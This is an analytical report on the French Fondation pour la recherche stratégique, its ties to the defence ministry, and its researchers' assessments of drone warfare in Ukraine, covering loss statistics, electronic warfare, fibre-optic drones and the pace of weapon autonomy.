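# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on drones and the lessons of the war in Ukraine

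## The foundation, its analysts and their sources

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS, "Foundation for Strategic Research") is a French think tank that works on defence and international security. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two researchers connected with the foundation, Philippe Gros and Vincent Tourret, have written and testified about how the two armies fight. Drones have become very important in that war, and both sides now build and lose millions of them each year. The French armed forces pay for some of the research because they have to decide now what equipment to own in the 2030s.

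Pierre Joxe, then defence minister, founded the institution in 1992, according to On Think Tanks' *Fondation pour la recherche stratégique*, an entry in a directory of policy institutes. A decree of February 1993 gave it public-utility status, which the French state grants to private non-profits it regards as serving the general interest. Xavier Pasco directs it. IAF's *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, a member profile on the International Astronautical Federation's site, puts the staff at 71 researchers, 26 of them permanent. The foundation's partners include the armed forces and foreign ministries, the prime minister's office, the atomic energy commission, European Union bodies, NATO, private firms and a few foreign governments. The profile also calls the foundation independent, but this needs some qualification.

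The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) received about €1.84 million in grants in 2024, according to its annual accounts, the *Bilan et Resultat*. The armed forces ministry gave €1,225,000, or two-thirds. The prime minister's services gave €233,100, the foreign ministry €70,000 and the interior ministry €60,000, bringing the French government's share to about 86%. The rest came from Asia, with €150,000 from Taipei's representative office, €63,520 from the Korea Foundation and €35,556 from Japan's foreign ministry. The foundation also earns fees from study contracts, which these figures exclude. It closed the year with a deficit of about €220,000.

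People also move between the foundation and the ministry. A lecturer at CIENS, a centre for strategic studies at the École normale supérieure in Paris, was deputy to the defence ministry's head of strategic affairs until 2005, directed the FRS from 2005 to 2008, and from 2015 held a senior post in the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy. That directorate leads foresight work for the military staffs, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Alice Rufo* (2024). None of this is unusual for a defence institute, but it means that "independent" here refers to the foundation's legal status and its analysts' freedom to sign their own conclusions, rather than to much distance from the ministry.

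Parliament also consults the foundation. Its deputy director, Bruno Tertrais, appeared before the defence committee in September 2023 with the heads of two other institutes. The Assemblée nationale published the hearing as *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Pascal Boniface* (2023). Gros appeared before the foreign affairs committee on 28 February 2024.

At the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur la guerre en Ukraine* (2024), the chairman introduced Gros as a *maître de recherche* (senior research fellow) at the FRS who had previously held several posts in the defence administration and had helped to draft doctrine for the armed forces' joint staff. Gros studies how new weapons change operations and what an army should therefore acquire.

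Tourret worked at the FRS under Gros from 2018 to 2022, then left for Montreal to write a doctorate on Russian strategic culture but remained an associate researcher at the FRS. In June 2025, while still an associate, he published his main paper on drones with a different institute, the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri). By the summer of 2026 he worked for Ifri, as he told Noël (2026) in an interview for the French strategy journal *Le Rubicon*. The 2025 paper opens with a notice that its opinions are the author's alone, so its claims do not represent the position of the FRS or Ifri.

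### The Observatoire des conflits futurs

The FRS and its neighbour Ifri are partners in the Observatoire des conflits futurs, a multi-year framework contract under which the client settles the terms once and then orders studies. They carry it out with the imagery-analysis company Geo4i, under the supervision of the army, navy and air force headquarters, according to Ifri's *Observatory on Future Conflicts*. Gros coordinates the observatory for the FRS and manages it jointly with Élie Tenenbaum, who directs Ifri's security studies centre.

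Its stated aims are to give the armed forces an independent view of how conflict will change up to 2035, to recommend changes to their capabilities, to compare the perspectives of the three services, and to bring junior researchers into the field. Tourret worked for the Observatoire at the FRS and now does so at Ifri. The studies Ifri lists also cover many subjects other than Ukraine, including Iran's allied militias, France's overseas bases and new anti-aircraft threats to French forces.

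The customer for the research is also its subject, which is most likely to affect the choice of questions. Three headquarters supervise the programme, and each has equipment plans to defend. If none of them wants a topic examined, it may never come up, and an outsider won't notice the gap.

The FRS's published texts may also contain only part of what its analysts have concluded. The contract provides for in-depth publications and seminars, but a study written for a military staff can draw on material that the staff would not want in print. The lack of an FRS publication on a particular drone question is therefore weak evidence that the foundation has no view on it.

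The funding matters most where the analysts move from describing the war in Ukraine to advising France. A French ministry has plenty of reason to care about a recommendation to buy less of one kind of equipment and more of another, but little reason to influence an estimate of how many tanks Russia has left in storage.

### The texts and what they rest on

Four groups of texts matter most here:

- *Guerre en Ukraine* (2022), by Gros and Tourret, is an FRS note dated 14 March 2022. It considers whether the Russian offensive was close to its "culminating point", Clausewitz's term for the moment when an attacker has worn down too far to overcome the defence.
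- Gros's testimony of 28 February 2024, which the Assemblée nationale published, deals with how long each side could sustain a war of attrition, meaning one decided by who can longer replace lost people and equipment.
- *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (2025), by Tourret, which Ifri published in June 2025, presents mass drone use as a potential military revolution. Tourret calls the process dronisation: the spread of expendable drones through every function of an army.
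- Two FRS studies from 2019 and 2020 bear on jamming and autonomy, and predate the full-scale invasion.

The method behind the post-2022 texts comes from Gros's team. Tourret described it to Noël as "techno-operational" analysis, which compares what an army believes about war with the technology it chose and the equipment it really has, then examines how it uses that equipment. His example is the suppression of enemy air defences. Russia has no dedicated concept for this mission and considers it unwise to assign it to the air force, but an analyst who only counted hardware would see its anti-radar missiles and assume it had a Western-style plan. Tourret reached such conclusions by reading Russian military publications, which he began collecting because relying on Western sources alone frustrated him. By the end of 2021 he had compiled the main ones going back to the mid-1990s.

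Evidence on the war itself comes mostly from open sources: photographs, videos, social media accounts, press reports and official briefings. The 2022 note relies on maps drawn by volunteers and on American officials' missile counts. It also cites Oryx, a website that lists equipment losses it can document with images. Gros and Tourret took from it a tally of about fifty Russian vehicles and air-defence systems destroyed by Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones. Such counts are minimums, since they leave out losses that nobody filmed or photographed. They probably also overstate drones' share of the losses, because drones, unlike artillery shells, film their own attacks.

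Gros and Tourret handled their material with some care. Ukraine said it had known the hour of the Russian attack and dispersed some of its forces in advance. The two analysts called this impossible to verify, but looked for signs of such a dispersal and found two. TB2s were still flying although Russia had struck their base in the first days, and on 25 February Ukraine hit a Russian airfield with a type of missile that Russia should have targeted first. They also reported the American count of 160 Russian missiles on the first day and about forty a day afterwards, but added that it seemed to leave out many air-launched weapons.

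Their main judgement, that the Russian army could plausibly fail to win in its existing configuration, held up well, since about three weeks later the army had left the Kyiv region. They also acknowledged that specialists, whether or not they expected an attack, had imagined a more limited campaign because they had read Moscow's intentions too rationally.

Two years on, Gros began his testimony by warning the deputies that the information was "contradictory and fragmentary" and that the view inside military staffs differed greatly from outsiders' readings. He took the number of Russian soldiers in Ukraine (more than 470,000) from Ukrainian intelligence, and the figures for armour delivered to the Russian army in 2023 (1,500 tanks and 2,500 other armoured vehicles) from the Russian defence ministry. He used imagery studies for how much of Russia's stored equipment had already gone.

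The same session illustrated the problem, as two well-informed speakers disagreed widely about the two sides' losses. General Christophe Gomart, a former head of French military intelligence, told the committee that as many Ukrainians as Russians had died, reasoning from the two or three shells that Russia fired for each Ukrainian one. Gros put Ukrainian losses at 42,000 and Russian losses at nearly 400,000 from all causes. His two figures may not be comparable, since he specified "all causes" only for the Russian one.

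Tourret's 2025 paper draws on a wider range of material: Russian military journals, a Ukrainian defence conference, British and American research institutes, and an interview with the Ukrainian activist Maria Berlinska. Few Western papers offer such a view from inside both armies. However, the people who supply the numbers have their own interests. An officer writing in a Russian journal may be arguing for a bigger budget, and a Ukrainian volunteer group has donors to persuade. Tourret is not always cautious with the figures either. His main text puts Russia's 2024 output of Shahed attack drones at 444 a month, which is the top of the likely range of 310 to 444 given in his footnote.

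The analysts also draw on contacts with serving officers, the hardest of their sources to check. One of the Observatoire's formal aims is to build ties between the armed forces and researchers, so the analysts presumably hear things they can't cite.

### Drones, electronic warfare and autonomy

"Drone" covers very different kinds of aircraft that fly without a pilot aboard. Reconnaissance drones use cameras to find targets and show gunners where their shells land. They include Russia's fixed-wing Orlan-10 and the Mavic, a small quadcopter that the Chinese firm DJI sells to civilians. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, usually straight into the target, though Le Grand Continent (2026) notes that soldiers also use FPV drones for surveillance. FPV drones reached the front in large numbers from the summer of 2023, and the two armies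 have since used up to 10,000 in a day, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How experience in Ukraine is redefining military balances*. Larger multicopters, such as Ukraine's Vampire, drop bombs and return to be used again.

A loitering munition circles over an area until a person or a machine finds a target, then dives on it. The Russian Lancet is the best-known example in this war, and French forces call the type a *munition téléopérée*. Loitering munitions are hard to distinguish clearly from FPV drones because both explode on their targets, but in practice a loitering munition can wait longer in the air. An FPV pilot usually takes off with a target in mind and a few minutes of battery.

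Long-range strike drones are more like slow, cheap cruise missiles. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. Russia has launched more than 600 long-range drones in a single night. Interceptor drones are designed to bring down other drones more cheaply than a missile can. *Robotisation du champ de bataille, enjeux de souveraineté pour la France*, a student report from the École de guerre économique (EGE), includes them in its list of drone types.

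Most of these machines depend on radio, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's links, sensors and navigation. Detection locates a drone or its pilot from their transmissions, which can bring artillery down on the pilot. Jamming floods the frequency with noise until the drone no longer receives its commands or the pilot's screen goes blank. Deception, often called spoofing, feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, so that it miscalculates its position and flies off course.

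One answer to a broken link is to need it less. Autonomy is the share of a weapon's tasks (navigation, finding a target, choosing it, striking it) that gets done without a human operator, and it grows task by task:

1. Under remote control, the pilot steers all the way.
2. With an autopilot, the drone holds itself steady and follows a route, while a person does everything that concerns the target.
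3. With terminal guidance, the operator typically marks a target on the screen and software steers the last stretch, so that jamming in the final seconds may come too late.
4. With target recognition, software picks out likely vehicles or people in the video and a person approves the strike.
5. With full autonomy, the software searches, chooses and strikes by itself.

The steps don't always come in that order. A Shahed navigates for hours without an operator, but it doesn't choose its target, because people set its destination before launch. Automated targeting is different again. It uses software to detect, sort or propose targets from sensor data and pass them to the units that fire. An army can use this software extensively and still fire ordinary guns.

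French policy uses categories that do not match the levels of this scale, which makes it easy to misread. In an opinion of April 2021, the armed forces ministry's ethics committee separated SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, fully autonomous lethal weapons) from SALIA (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*, lethal weapons that include some autonomy). France renounces SALA but allows itself SALIA. The committee defined SALA narrowly, as weapons able to change their own operating rules beyond the framework set for them and to act without the command assessing the situation. With SALIA, commanders may leave even identification and engagement to the software, provided that they have assessed the situation, take responsibility, and set limits of time, place and conditions. A drone ordered to hunt tanks in one valley for the next half hour could therefore choose and strike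 its own target and still count as SALIA.

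## Whether mass drone use has changed how the war is fought

In March 2022 Gros and Tourret published an explanation of why the Russian invasion was failing that relied little on drones. By June 2025 Tourret was writing that drones caused most of the losses in Ukraine and that their mass use looked like a military revolution. Other analysts think "revolution" is the wrong word, though they mostly agree with him about what soldiers at the front now do differently. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a revolution and how reliable the loss figures are.

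### The war before mass drones

In their 2022 paper, Gros and Tourret argue mostly from troop numbers. Russia wanted to replace the Ukrainian government and disarm the country, which in practice meant controlling all of it, including the big cities. It had planned to seize Kyiv quickly against weak resistance, and the units that crossed the border lacked the supplies and preparation for a major war. Gros and Tourret put the ground force at about 120 battalion tactical groups of 600 to 1,000 soldiers each. Russia had already committed all of them, and they made up more than 70% of what its army could field. Ukrainian intelligence claimed to have destroyed 13 of these groups and put 18 out of action, about a quarter of the total. Gros and Tourret couldn't verify the claim but thought it fitted the other estimates.

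They estimated, partly from the siege of Grozny in 2000, that taking Kyiv alone would probably require 150,000 to 200,000 troops. Russia had 120,000 to 130,000 for the whole country. They therefore thought the attack would probably lose strength soon, unless the Ukrainian defence wore out at the same time, and that the likely result was a stalemate lasting months or even years.

Drones play a small part in Gros and Tourret's account. They cited about fifty TB2 kills from Oryx, under 5% of the more than 1,100 pieces of heavy Russian equipment that the site had documented as destroyed, abandoned or captured. The TB2s' share of the equipment Ukraine destroyed was higher, perhaps a tenth, because crews had abandoned a great deal of equipment intact. Gros and Tourret also noted that Ukrainian ambushes combined reconnaissance drones with tanks and artillery, and that Russia had used drones and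 loitering munitions more heavily from 9 March. But they considered a shortage of supply trucks the most important equipment gap.

### Gros on stocks and the drone exception

When Gros testified in February 2024, the front had barely moved for about a year. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the session, he focused mainly on which side could keep replacing its losses. He said neither Russia nor Ukraine and its Western backers could build weapons fast enough to sustain fighting of that intensity. He made an exception for drones, because both sides' output was rising rapidly, but said the two armies were relying on existing stocks for everything else.

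By his figures, 70 to 90% of the 1,500 tanks that the Russian army received in 2023 were old ones restored in workshops, so only 150 to 450 were new. The same calculation for the other 2,500 armoured vehicles gives 250 to 750 new ones. Russia had lost more tanks and armoured vehicles in the battle for Avdiivka, a town it had just taken, than its factories built new in the whole of 2023. It had also removed about 40% of the heavy weapons from its main storage bases, and more than half of the artillery, starting with the pieces in the best condition.

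Drones are easier to mass-produce than heavy weapons because they use civilian electronics. Gros told a deputy that nobody can build a modern tank or howitzer the way Soviet tractor factories turned out T-34s eighty years ago. The Russian Lancet drone contains 168 electronic components, of which Russia makes four, and most of the others are American. Sanctions can slow this trade, but each time officials identify a middleman, another supply route has time to open. Ukraine's drones rely on Chinese technology.

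Gros was less impressed by the damage drones did. He said FPV drones damaged more vehicles than they destroyed, so repair mattered as much as replacement. Ukraine led in FPV drones, but Russia was catching up through mass and imitation, and the balance shifted every few months. At longer range, cheap Iranian-designed drones were wearing down Ukraine's air defences, while Ukraine had begun to hit the Russian oil and gas industry. Neither army could yet find and strike large numbers of movable targets, such as command posts, 150 to 200 kilometres behind the front. Gros said that whichever side managed this would gain a decisive advantage.

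Gros saw drones as an important part of a war of attrition, but he did not speak of a revolution. Production has grown enormously since he testified, so it would be unfair to treat his testimony as his view of the war in 2026. According to Polytechnique Insights, Ukrainian authorities reported 800,000 drones built in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, with a target of 5 million for 2025. Tourret puts the 2024 figure at 1.5 million. Tsiporah Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives only 20,000 a month for 2024, or 240,000 for the year, which is either a mistake or a count of something narrower. Fried and Tourret agree on about 200,000 deliveries a month afterwards.

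Ukraine had good reason to push the one kind of production that was growing. Gros thought that a sustained effort by Ukrainian and European industry could strengthen the country's defence but not do much more. According to *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, an analysis on the Ukrainian site Texty, it was clear by the end of 2024 that Western countries would not mobilise their economies as they had in the last century's wars of attrition. Ukraine had to find new approaches while it held the line.

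### Tourret's case for a revolution

For Tourret, a military revolution requires more than new weapons and tactics. It also has to change how armies are organised and what they understand by war and victory, and it goes together with a change in how a society produces things and mobilises its people. He argues that dronisation works like motorisation. The engine was not a weapon, but armies put it into everything and then had to reorganise around it. This is why he refuses to discuss the drone as a "miracle weapon".

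He argues that artillery and intelligence support reached the troops slowly or not at all, so they paired drones with whatever guns, tanks and aircraft they had, and then turned the drones themselves into munitions. From the summer of 2022 both sides became much better at bringing drones down. Even types meant for repeated use, such as the Orlan-10 and the Mavic, now last about five days on average. The armies responded by making drones simpler, since there is little point in perfecting a machine that will be gone within a week. Each replacement can carry a different radio or warhead, so armies can change their drones quickly, whereas design flaws in a tank fleet last for decades.

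Constant replacement requires a different kind of industry, which Tourret connects to his idea of "participatory war". In Ukraine, volunteer groups and a state innovation body called Brave1 take problems from the front and look for quick solutions. Manufacturers, many of them founded by patriotic entrepreneurs, build the drones with a 25% profit margin on each one delivered. Volunteers and soldiers then finish them in workshops behind the lines, fitting the radios and explosives needed against the enemy's local defences. Citizens help pay through an online fundraising platform. The people who fund, design and fly the drones are in direct contact, which Tourret sees as the kind of social change his definition requires.

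Drones have made it very dangerous for troops to gather at the front, so both armies have spread out and given up much of their armour. Tourret quotes Russian military writers who say that ten men or fewer can hold off an attacking force as large as a reinforced company, well over a hundred soldiers. Attacks by whole battalions need so much reconnaissance, jamming, air defence and artillery support that armies can rarely mount them. Instead, infantry infiltrate in small groups or rush forward on fast, unarmoured vehicles. The front is full of gaps, although it looks like a continuous line on a map.

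The last step concerns whole operations, in what Tourret calls "multi-fire, multi-domain" combat. Drones, artillery, rockets, aircraft and electronic warfare are used together against the same targets, and software such as Ukraine's Delta system combines the data from their sensors. An army has to defeat the enemy's drones before its troops can move, much as gunners used to silence the enemy's guns first. It achieves surprise less by manoeuvre than by introducing something the other side can't yet counter. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, and Russia was preparing to do the same.

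That reorganisation is good evidence for Tourret, since his test requires it. The social part of his argument is weaker. He concedes that Russia has no "popular military-industrial complex" like Ukraine's and still buys from the top down, largely from established firms. Yet Russia has published production figures similar to Ukraine's, according to Polytechnique Insights. If a centralised state can fight with drones on this scale, participatory war may be Ukraine's way of doing so rather than part of the revolution. Tourret is also more confident in the body of the paper, where he writes that dronisation "clearly" meets the conditions, than in the title, where he calls the revolution "potential".

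### The case against

Stacie Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that drones transformed the battlefield but did not revolutionise warfare. Most still had human pilots, they were not broadly networked, and their small size kept their effects local. An FPV drone could reach about six times as far as the best anti-tank weapon, but it usually only disabled a large vehicle, which artillery or aircraft then had to destroy. Even a large number of small drones could not match the explosive power of an artillery barrage. Drones were most important for watching the enemy and directing artillery fire. In her view, older weapons could already do all these jobs, and the novelty was that drones were cheap enough to do them everywhere.

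Pettyjohn said drones might still reshape military doctrine and organisation and become truly revolutionary if they gained more autonomy and were more widely connected with other weapons. Sixteen months later, Tourret described some of these changes, including shared targeting software and separate drone branches. Autonomy had advanced less. Marie Küntzler noted in *Les drones kamikazes* (December 2025), a paper for the Brussels peace research group GRIP, that human pilots still flew most of the one-way attack drones in Ukraine or programmed them with fixed coordinates. By Pettyjohn's criteria, the war had moved towards a revolution but had not clearly reached one.

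Fried calls drones a tactical revolution but not yet a "strategic disruption". In many sectors tanks no longer manoeuvre, and a small drone team can hit supplies 50 kilometres behind the front. But wars still depend on territory, manpower, industry and political will, and drones have not given either side a breakthrough. New countermeasures often arrive within weeks. Fried is not entirely consistent about how big the change is. The paper opens by likening drone swarms to the German blitzkrieg but later cites the blitzkrieg as a transformation that drones have not matched.

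The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence that drones haven't changed how the war is fought. Two armies that adopt the same weapon at about the same speed tend to cancel each other out, and Pettyjohn herself gives this as a reason why drones brought no decisive edge. If drones stop both sides from massing troops for an attack, the static front is partly a result of the change. Fried asks whether drones decide wars, while Tourret asks whether they alter how armies fight and organise themselves, which they could do without deciding wars.

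Küntzler distrusts the word "revolution." The phrase "revolution in military affairs" became popular in the United States in the 1990s, largely through Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term strategic assessment. Drawing on the scholars Colin Gray and Christophe Wasinski, she argues that such revolutions are labels that analysts and officials construct, often with institutional interests behind them. Her warning is a fair reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether mass drone use has changed how the war is fought.

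She also objects, more practically, that drones owe their effect to low cost and large numbers rather than to any special quality of the machine. Tourret could accept nearly all of this, because he thinks cost and numbers are what have changed. She adds that a Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, against 480 to 700 for a Russian Iskander ballistic missile, and that defenders stop far more of the drones. She cites a calculation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that ballistic missiles and some cruise missiles deliver explosive to Ukrainian targets more cheaply per kilogram than drones do.

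But Ukraine's interception rate fell in 2025. According to a project that tracks Shahed attacks, cited by the analytical website Re: Russia (2025), Ukraine stopped 94 to 97% of the drones between August 2024 and February 2025, but only 82% in May and 86% in June. In a raid of 600 drones, a fall from 95 to 82% raises the number that get through from 30 to 108. Küntzler's own figures are 87% for September and 80% for October. This fits Gros's remark that cheap drones wear defences down. A price per kilogram delivered also leaves out what the defender spends on interception.

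### Who counts the losses, and what they count

Analysts attribute a large and apparently growing share of losses to drones, which at first looks like the best evidence for a revolution in how the war is fought.

| Share ascribed to drones | Where and when | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 45% | Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences | Tourret |
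| 60–70% | Ukraine, 2025 | "All losses across all categories" | Tourret |
| Up to 75% | Ukraine, around 2025 | Combat losses on both sides | Fried |
| Over 75% | Ukraine, since summer 2023 | Armoured vehicles and bunkers, FPV drones only | Polytechnique Insights |
| 93.7% | Ukraine, January 2026 | Russian soldiers whom Ukraine reports killed | Polytechnique Insights |

These figures do not form a trend, because some cover vehicles, some soldiers and some both. Tourret's figure of 60 to 70% is based on a report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Küntzler cites the same report for Russian losses, so Tourret's phrase "all losses" would be too broad.

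The January 2026 figure comes from General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief. He credited drone units with nearly 29,700 of the 31,700 Russian soldiers his army reported killed that month. This is one army's count of its enemy's dead, and it doesn't show how Ukrainians die. The units also have a reason to claim as much as they can, because Ukraine awards them credits for results, which they have been able to spend on new equipment since May 2025. The bias towards filmed strikes applies here too.

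Even an accurate count of losses will overstate what drones achieve on their own if it credits each loss to the last weapon that hit. In a study of tanks published by Ifri in November 2025, Léo Péria-Peigné argues that drones mostly finish off vehicles that mines, artillery or breakdowns have already stopped, often after the crew has left. Küntzler reports from the same study that heavily protected tanks can take fifty drones or more.

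Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80% of small drones on the Ukrainian front miss their targets. They attribute the drones' large share of Russian losses more to Ukraine's lack of artillery than to the drones' effectiveness. For example, if drones destroy 60 vehicles in a month and artillery destroys 40, the drones' share is 60%. If shells then run short and artillery destroys only 20, the drones' share rises to 75%, even though they still destroy 60 vehicles and total losses have fallen.

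Absolute numbers avoid that problem and bear more directly on the attrition Gros described. Polytechnique Insights compares the 31,700 deaths reported for January with the 22,000 new Russian recruits that month. In 2023, Russia replaced its losses and enlarged its force in Ukraine from 320,000 to more than 470,000, according to the Ukrainian intelligence figures Gros used. If the January figures are roughly right, drones have helped reverse that growth. However, Ukraine supplied the death count, and a single month is limited evidence. Each side also needs more drones to achieve the same effect as the other adapts.

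The shell shortage matters most to the argument about revolution, because if drones are only a substitute for missing artillery, an army with enough shells should have much less use for them. The Ukrainian officers whom Watling and Reynolds interviewed insisted on combining drones with artillery. A lack of shells can explain why Ukraine turned to drones first, but not why Russia also built up its drone forces when it had far more shells. At the February 2024 hearing, General Gomart put Russian fire at about 10,000 shells a day, against Ukraine's 3,000 to 5,000. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to add 79,000 drone personnel in 2026, which would nearly double the total to 165,000.

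## Jamming and the pace of autonomy in combat

Russia reportedly plans to recruit drone personnel on a scale that would make little sense if it expected its drones to fight by themselves soon. In 2020, before the invasion, two FRS researchers also expected people to stay at the controls for a long time, and did not foresee real autonomy until around 2040. Jamming has since given both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to adopt autonomy sooner, but that reason is weaker now that operators can control drones through cheap fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed.

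### What FRS researchers expected before the war

The FRS produced two studies with the firm Eurocrise for a series called the Observatoire de l'armée de Terre 2035, under a defence ministry contract. In *Impacts de l’intelligence artificielle dans le champ de bataille sur les fonctions*, Mazzuchi, Lassalle and Mourtont (2019) asked what AI could do for the army by 2035. They cited estimates that a general AI, able to handle many kinds of task, was 80 to 120 years away, so they wrote mostly about software that does one job and leaves the judgement to a person. They expected intelligence work to change first, with software sorting images and intercepts before an analyst saw them. They also saw uses in predicting vehicle breakdowns, spotting intruders in computer networks, driving supply convoys and flying small drones that map a town for the infantry.

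They already connected jamming with autonomy. A robot that needs its operator is of little use once the enemy cuts the radio link, so they wanted army doctrine to settle how much a machine may do on its own when that happens. But they thought the legal duty to tell fighters from civilians would lead the army to restrict autonomous lethal weapons. They wrote that no army had a weapon in service that decided by itself to open fire, though they noted that the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has such a mode, which the navy never uses in operations.

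They sketched three mutually exclusive scenarios for 2035 and attached no probabilities to them:

- Civilian companies lead, and the armed forces adapt what these companies sell. AI works mostly in headquarters and on bases, because civilian products cope badly with a battlefield.
- France makes military AI and robotics its top priority after the great powers pull ahead. Swarms of drones map African megacities in real time, but robot sentries may not open fire by themselves.
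- Fear of killer robots leads the United States to push for bans through NATO and the United Nations. Armies keep AI for sorting images, protecting networks and other repetitive work.

France does not field a weapon that picks out and attacks people by itself in any of these futures. Even in the most ambitious one, only special forces get AI-guided munitions, because each round costs too much to issue to other units.

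The dates come from Fouillet and Lassalle's *Les systèmes automatisés vont-ils redéfinir la nature du combat terrestre ?* (2020). They drew them largely from the published doctrine of the United States, China, Russia and Israel, and said they assumed that plans would proceed without delays, budget changes or technological breakthroughs. They also stated that the analysis represented only their own views, so it isn't an official FRS forecast.

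On those assumptions, armies would mass automated machines until 2035, with each operator running 6 to 20 at a time and approving their shots. The turning point would come around 2040 with swarms, groups of machines that coordinate among themselves and carry out whole missions. Fouillet and Lassalle counted any machine that can detect an obstacle and steer around it as autonomous, a definition broad enough to include many hobby drones. Because single machines can meet that definition so easily, the 2040 date is a forecast more about swarms than about single weapons.

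They expected the French army to use small reconnaissance and relay drones, software that computes target coordinates, and robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They did not expect it to use armed robots, partly because Scorpion, the army's programme of networked vehicles, did not include them.

The greater concern was an enemy with masses of cheap autonomous machines, which could saturate French defences, absorb its losses and make attrition central to land warfare again. If France automated little, it would fall steadily behind. It could instead surround its units with a protective "dome" of automated drones and robots, or go further and allow autonomous weapons under tight limits. For example, these weapons might attack only other machines, or switch to autonomy on a human order for a set time and place.

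Fouillet and Lassalle rated jamming as France's most effective defence, but they cautioned that jamming broad enough to stop a massed attack would also jam French drones, and that newer drones could keep flying without any signal.

### How jamming stops a drone, and the ways round it

An FPV pilot needs two radio links, one to send commands to the drone and one to receive its video. To break the command link, a jammer's signal only has to be stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the drone has an advantage of 2,500 to one over an equally powerful transmitter 5 kilometres away. The drone is therefore most vulnerable in its last seconds, when it approaches a vehicle with a jammer on the roof and drops so low that hills and trees block the pilot's signal. A commercial drone that loses its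 link typically hovers or flies home, but an FPV drone in a dive will probably miss or crash.

The simplest response to jamming is to change frequency. A jammer covers only certain bands at useful power, so a drone on an unusual band gets through until the enemy identifies that band. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), an Ifri study that draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, describes how the two sides adapted to each other. Russia began with jammers on trucks, and the Ukrainians responded with signal amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries. During 2023, jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms, light enough for a soldier to carry, while listening posts identified the drones' frequencies so that the jammers could target them.

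This race is continuous, so workshops have to keep refitting radios as drones in stock go out of date. Tourret adds that the number of devices has saturated some radio bands. Fouillet and Lassalle were right to worry that jammers also hurt their own side. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jammers can bring down friendly networks, so units often have to coordinate jamming down to the platoon.

Some drones replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which unreels behind them and carries both the commands and the video. The enemy has no radio signal to jam or detect, and the pilot keeps a clear picture even inside a trench or a building. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine experimented with these drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, and Russia stepped up its own production from November 2024. Russian fibre-optic drones usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres,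 with some reports of 50 or even 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and it can snag or break.

Terminal guidance uses a small onboard computer and a camera to steer the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the image and need no training data. Better ones use machine learning to recognise the type of object, which helps them track it in cluttered scenes. The extra hardware is destroyed with the drone. Makers also have to tune each system to a particular airframe, so soldiers can't move it to another drone in the field. The team has to choose between day and night sensors for each mission. Terminal guidance doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target.

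### Why a cheap cable slows the move to autonomy

The further a jammer reaches, the more of a drone's flight its software has to handle. If the pilot loses the link 300 metres from a tank, a simple tracker is enough. If the pilot loses it at 3 kilometres, the drone may have to navigate without satellite signals, search the area and work out which of several vehicles to attack. An army that keeps adding software to cope with jamming can end up with a weapon that chooses its own target, without having decided to build one.

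The fibre-optic cable removes much of this pressure towards autonomy. The pilot sees and steers until impact, so nobody has to trust software to tell a tank from a tractor, or an enemy tank from a friendly one. For a strike 15 kilometres away, few options are better. But a Shahed can't trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres, and each fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot. The case for autonomy therefore remains strong at long range and wherever pilots are scarcer than drones.

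Tourret expects armies to use more AI, both to counter electronic interference and because people can no longer coordinate so many machines, data flows and effects. In June 2025 he wrote that the year was shaping up as a "frantic race toward fully automated warfare". The race was real, but the automation that reached the front was much more limited. Kostiuk and colleagues, who cover events to the end of 2025, found Ukrainian units flying three to eight drones together using software from the company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. The software assigns routes, roles and timing, while people set the objectives.

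Soldiers at the front remained cautious about larger swarms, partly because the drones in a swarm have to communicate with one another, and jamming can disrupt those links too. Jamming therefore encourages armies to make each drone more independent, but it also hinders the cooperation between drones that Fouillet and Lassalle expected around 2040.

In June 2024, General Pierre Schill, then head of the French army, forecast that electronic warfare would erode the advantage of small drones, Defense News reported. Jammers did multiply, but small drones have kept their advantage so far. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70% in 2025, though these figures have the same weaknesses as other loss counts in this war.

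Schill seems to have underrated how often a cheap weapon can fail and still be worth using. Watling and Reynolds found that most small drones miss, but an army can still benefit from building more of them. Small drones may yet lose their advantage, but guns and interceptor drones now look more likely than jammers to cause this. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a shift towards physical interception for this reason. In their summary they write that fibre-optic drones made the jamming race obsolete, but this is an overstatement, since they later call electronic warfare essential for survival and manoeuvre.

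### Software that finds targets for other weapons

Armies have automated the search for targets faster than they have automated the weapons. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle, software recognises the type and puts its position on a shared map, and a commander decides whether to attack it and with what.

Kostiuk and colleagues credit Ukraine's Delta system and software from the American company Palantir with cutting decision time from days to minutes, because commanders receive likely targets instead of thousands of hours of raw video. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, shortens the time between detecting a target and responding with artillery. The Saker Scout drone can identify up to 64 types of military target on its own and send their coordinates despite jamming.

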